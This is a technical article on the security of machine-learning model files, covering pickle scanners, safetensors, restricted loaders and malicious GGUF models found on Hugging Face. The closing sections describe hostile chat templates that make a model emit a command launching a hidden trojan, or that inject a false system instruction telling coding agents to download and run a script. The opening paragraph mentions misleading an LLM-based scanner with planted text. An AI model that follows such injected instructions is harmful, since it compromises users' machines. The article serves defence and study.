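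An attacker could also put text in a model file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once, with a false assurance that the dangerous steps were part of a normal PyTorch start-up, and DITTO still caught the attack. One attempt is weak evidence that DITTO would withstand a determined attacker. A person can still check DITTO's verdict against its record of suspicious steps, which it keeps separate.

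### False alarms when attacks are rare

About one in 11 files in this test was malicious. The share on a real hub is far smaller, so at the same detection and false-positive rates, more of the files a scanner flags there would be harmless.

Suppose that one file in 10,000 is malicious, which is close to the rate Zhao and colleagues found for models, and that a scanner catches every malicious file. At DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7%, the scanner would raise about 70 false alarms for each malicious file it found, so a flagged file would have roughly a 1.4% chance of being malicious. At PickleScan's rate of 25.1% in the earlier test, it would raise about 2,510 false alarms for each malicious file, and the chance would fall to 0.04%.

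DITTO's F1 score would drop from 0.966 to about 0.03 under these conditions, even though the scanner would be unchanged. To raise only one false alarm for each real attack, a scanner would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, about 70 times lower than DITTO's.

A hub that automatically blocked everything DITTO flagged would therefore block about 70 legitimate files to stop one attack, and their owners would complain. Sending the flagged files to human reviewers is more realistic. Checking 71 files to find one attack is tedious but possible, especially when each comes with a short record of what it would do. Reviewers couldn't check 2,511 files for each attack, and a user who sees that many warnings has good reason to stop reading them.

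## Safer file formats and restricted loaders

Safer file formats and restricted loaders limit what a model file can do, whereas scanners try to predict what it would do and will sometimes be wrong. A format such as safetensors cannot encode instructions for the loader to run. A restricted loader opens pickle files but allows only approved functions and classes.

### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with eight bytes that store the header's length. The JSON header that follows gives each tensor's name, data type and shape, and where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is the tensor data.

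Take a model with a single tensor named "w", an array of two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the six numbers fill 24 bytes. The header reads `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`, which is 57 characters long, and the whole file is 89 bytes:

| Position in the file | Length in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 8 | The number 57, the length of the header |
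| 8 to 64 | 57 | The header |
| 65 to 88 | 24 | The six numbers, row by row |

The file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows the same pattern. Its header gives one tensor of 768 32-bit numbers start and end positions 3,072 bytes apart. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch only the header over the internet, so a user can see what a file contains before downloading gigabytes of weights.

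To load the example, the library reads the header, checks that 2 × 3 × 4 equals the 24 bytes between the two positions, and puts those bytes into an array. It never looks up a function named in the file, which is the step that makes pickle dangerous. If an attacker put a program in the data section, the library would treat it as tensor values. The header may also contain notes, but only as text. The library does not act on them, but another program might. Unit 42's attacks on three other libraries used metadata of this general kind.

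A bug in the safetensors library could still let a malformed file do damage. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the security firm Trail of Bits look for such bugs before they made safetensors their default. Two consultants spent one week on the review in March 2023 and reported ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported no critical flaw leading to code execution. That is a fair summary for the library's own loader, because the one problem that allowed code execution was in the separate conversion utility.

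The auditors singled out the library's failure to check whether the tensors filled the file. Anyone could add data at the end, and the result might also be a valid file in another format, so two programs could load different models from it. To demonstrate this, the auditors published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face changed the library to reject extra data. By the end of April, Dahlgren and colleagues considered nine of the ten problems resolved. The library still accepts empty tensors because PyTorch produces them.

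Hugging Face did not follow every recommendation. The auditors wanted it to abandon JSON eventually, because programs read unusual JSON differently, such as a header that lists the same name twice. The format now forbids duplicate names, but according to its documentation, some programs may not enforce the rule. A one-week audit of a 2023 version also cannot rule out later mistakes. The best reason for confidence is probably the library's small size, which leaves less room for mistakes. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines of code, against 210,000 for the library behind the H5 format.

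### How much pickle remains

Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. The company transferred the project to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2026 (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). But the default mainly affects new models, and the hub still holds years of older ones.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. They also reported that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only in pickle, and that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising. Qin and colleagues later found pickle in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. One of those 929, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

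The 45% and 9% figures are not directly comparable. Both studies set the threshold for popularity at about 1,000 monthly downloads, but Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues included only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle by file extension, which can overcount, whereas Qin and colleagues checked files that had no valid scan result and excluded 580 that did not need pickle to load. New models probably use pickle less than old ones, but nobody has yet measured the difference by counting both in the same way.

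Pickle persists partly because PyTorch's standard saving function still uses it by default (PyTorch, *Serialization semantics*), so a researcher who follows the basic instructions produces a pickle file without choosing the format. Hugging Face said in April that it was working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself could use safetensors. Version 5 of Transformers has gone further by dropping the option to save weights in pickle.

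Converting old models to safer formats can be difficult. Kellas and colleagues point to compatibility problems, and owners who do convert a model often keep the pickle copy for programs that expect it. Some specialised libraries also save a whole Python object, including its settings and helper classes, rather than only its tensors. Moving to safetensors would require storing those parts elsewhere and rewriting the code that reassembles the model, which is a large task for a volunteer whose library already works.

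### PyTorch's weights-only loader

People who still need pickle files can use PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only loader. It follows a file's instructions but checks every function or class they name against an allowlist, a list of approved items. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* limited the original list to simple Python values, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and the classes PyTorch uses for tensors. A normal weights file needs nothing else. If a file names a function that starts other programs, the loader stops with an error before that function can run.

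PyTorch introduced this loader in version 1.13, in 2022, but left it off by default, so it protected only users who turned it on. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, made it the default. Researchers have since found flaws in the loader, which PyTorch has fixed, so users need to keep PyTorch up to date.

Old versions of PyTorch are also risky because other software may rely on the default setting. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, concerns a part of Transformers used for training that called PyTorch's loading function without turning on the restriction. PyTorch 2.6 and later turn it on by default, but with an earlier version a malicious file could run code.

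The restriction also blocks some harmless models. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers about the new default, mikaylagawarecki explained that files containing a whole model object would now fail to load, and that users would have to approve other unlisted items one by one. The error message includes instructions for approving an item, but somebody still has to decide whether the item is safe. Most users just want the model to load, and they can turn the restriction off with one setting.

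Kellas and colleagues estimated how often models need functions or classes that are not on PyTorch's allowlist. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle and were able to analyse 1,426 of them. Without loading the models, they listed the functions and classes that each file would use and compared them with the allowlist. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed something that was not on it. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. All the conflicts involved 36 functions and classes, many of them from common libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

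Some libraries avoid loading errors by turning off PyTorch's default restriction for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this because its models need classes that aren't on PyTorch's allowed list. One of these models, which finds names of people and places in English text, has been downloaded over a million times. Anyone who loads it with Flair's own function loses PyTorch's protection and may never learn that it was off. Hugging Face's scanner marks the same model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read through its operations and Flair's source code to establish that it was harmless, and hardly any user will do that.

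### A separate allowlist for each library

The fixed list causes problems because it suits few files other than PyTorch's own. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate list for each library. It uses the library's public source code, which shows what the library's models can contain. A legitimate Flair model, for example, should need only the classes and functions that Flair uses to build one.

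PickleBall analyses the source code before anyone opens a model file. It produces one list of items that a file may import and a shorter list of functions that it may call. It starts with the class of the model and works outwards:

1. If the class has its own method for rebuilding itself from a pickle file, PickleBall adds the function used by that method to both lists. It then examines the types of data that the function needs.
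2. If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class to the import list. It then examines the class's variants and the types of all its parts.
3. It repeats this for every new class it meets, until none are left.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small library. Its Model class contains only a tensor, whose class rebuilds it by calling a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall puts Model on the import list and then examines the tensor. It adds the weight-reading function to both the import and call lists. That function needs only a file name, which is plain text. A file that follows this policy can therefore import only Model and the weight-reading function, and can call only that function. An attacker's file that names a function for running commands immediately violates the policy.

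Python makes this analysis difficult because a program can add parts to an object while running, and the source code may not mention them. PickleBall allows for some gaps by substituting an inert placeholder when a file imports something that is not on the list. It raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder, so a model that never uses the unlisted item still loads.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to the loading time. PyTorch's weights-only loader loaded about 22% fewer of the harmless models. Qin and colleagues point out that YOLO models account for 36 of PickleBall's 51 failures. One cause is `getattr`, which also causes false alarms in scanners.

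PickleBall's success in stopping all 84 malicious models is limited evidence of its security, since 82 came from earlier studies of Hugging Face and the makers of those models had no reason to plan for PickleBall. An attacker who knew the policy could try to do damage using only the functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave open whether one is possible. They also had to edit some of the libraries by hand, usually adding a few lines, before PickleBall could analyse them. It is reasonable to expect this work of a library's maintainers but not of each user, so it would probably be most practical for every library to publish a policy with each release.

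### Hidden programs and hostile templates

GGUF is a single-file format for running language models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Like safetensors, it stores data rather than pickle instructions, but it also holds metadata, usually including a chat template. JFrog describes how a malicious template could run code through llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, before version 0.2.72. Current software generally runs templates in a restricted environment.

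The attacks that Düzgün found for the security project Malspark work inside that environment. Their templates add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security had demonstrated such templates in 2025 and later tested them on 18 models. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all of Hugging Face's nearly 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Düzgün counts these downloads as victims in the headline, but nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

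An account named Mir2k had uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running GGUF models does not read. The models worked normally and their templates were clean. On 26 November the attacker added an instruction to both templates for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Anyone who had downloaded a model before the change, or pinned an early version, had the hidden program on disk but not the altered template.

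An account named timdedid uploaded the other three, which were identical copies of one small model and contained no hidden program. Their template targeted coding agents. When a user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

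Loading the files was harmless in both cases. The attacks required a person or an agent to act on the model's output, which makes them less reliable than a malicious pickle file. But people often copy commands from chatbots, and many coding agents run them without asking for approval.

Safetensors would have blocked this way of distributing hidden programs. Its loader requires the tensors to fill the data section exactly, so the 89-byte example file above would fail to load with even one extra byte. Hugging Face added this check after the 2023 audit. The check does not stop an attacker from hiding data inside the tensors themselves, which researchers had demonstrated by 2021, although something would still have to extract and run that data.

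Safetensors does not protect against a hostile template. A safetensors model has the same kind of template as a GGUF model, but stores it in a separate file that the weight loader never reads. The timdedid attack would work just as well with a safetensors model.

We can infer little about other attacks on the hub from the scan's count of five malicious GGUF models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Düzgün's scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. Reading a template can reveal a suspicious command, but a template that tells a model to recommend one product or leave out a warning looks much like a legitimate instruction. The scan also covered only a single day. On 25 November, it would have found the Mir2k templates clean, though the hidden programs were already there.

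Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert about the five models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

All five models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled them and that downloads had reached 2,807. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama's own library, with 173 downloads and a fingerprint identical to the malicious file's.

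Düzgün has released a free tool that checks GGUF files for malicious templates and hidden data, and can rebuild a file without them while leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool and recommends reading its code before using it. Users can also replace the template, since llama.cpp accepts one from a separate file. ThreatRoundup advises companies to supply a template they have reviewed, and to keep agents that can run commands away from machines with real accounts.
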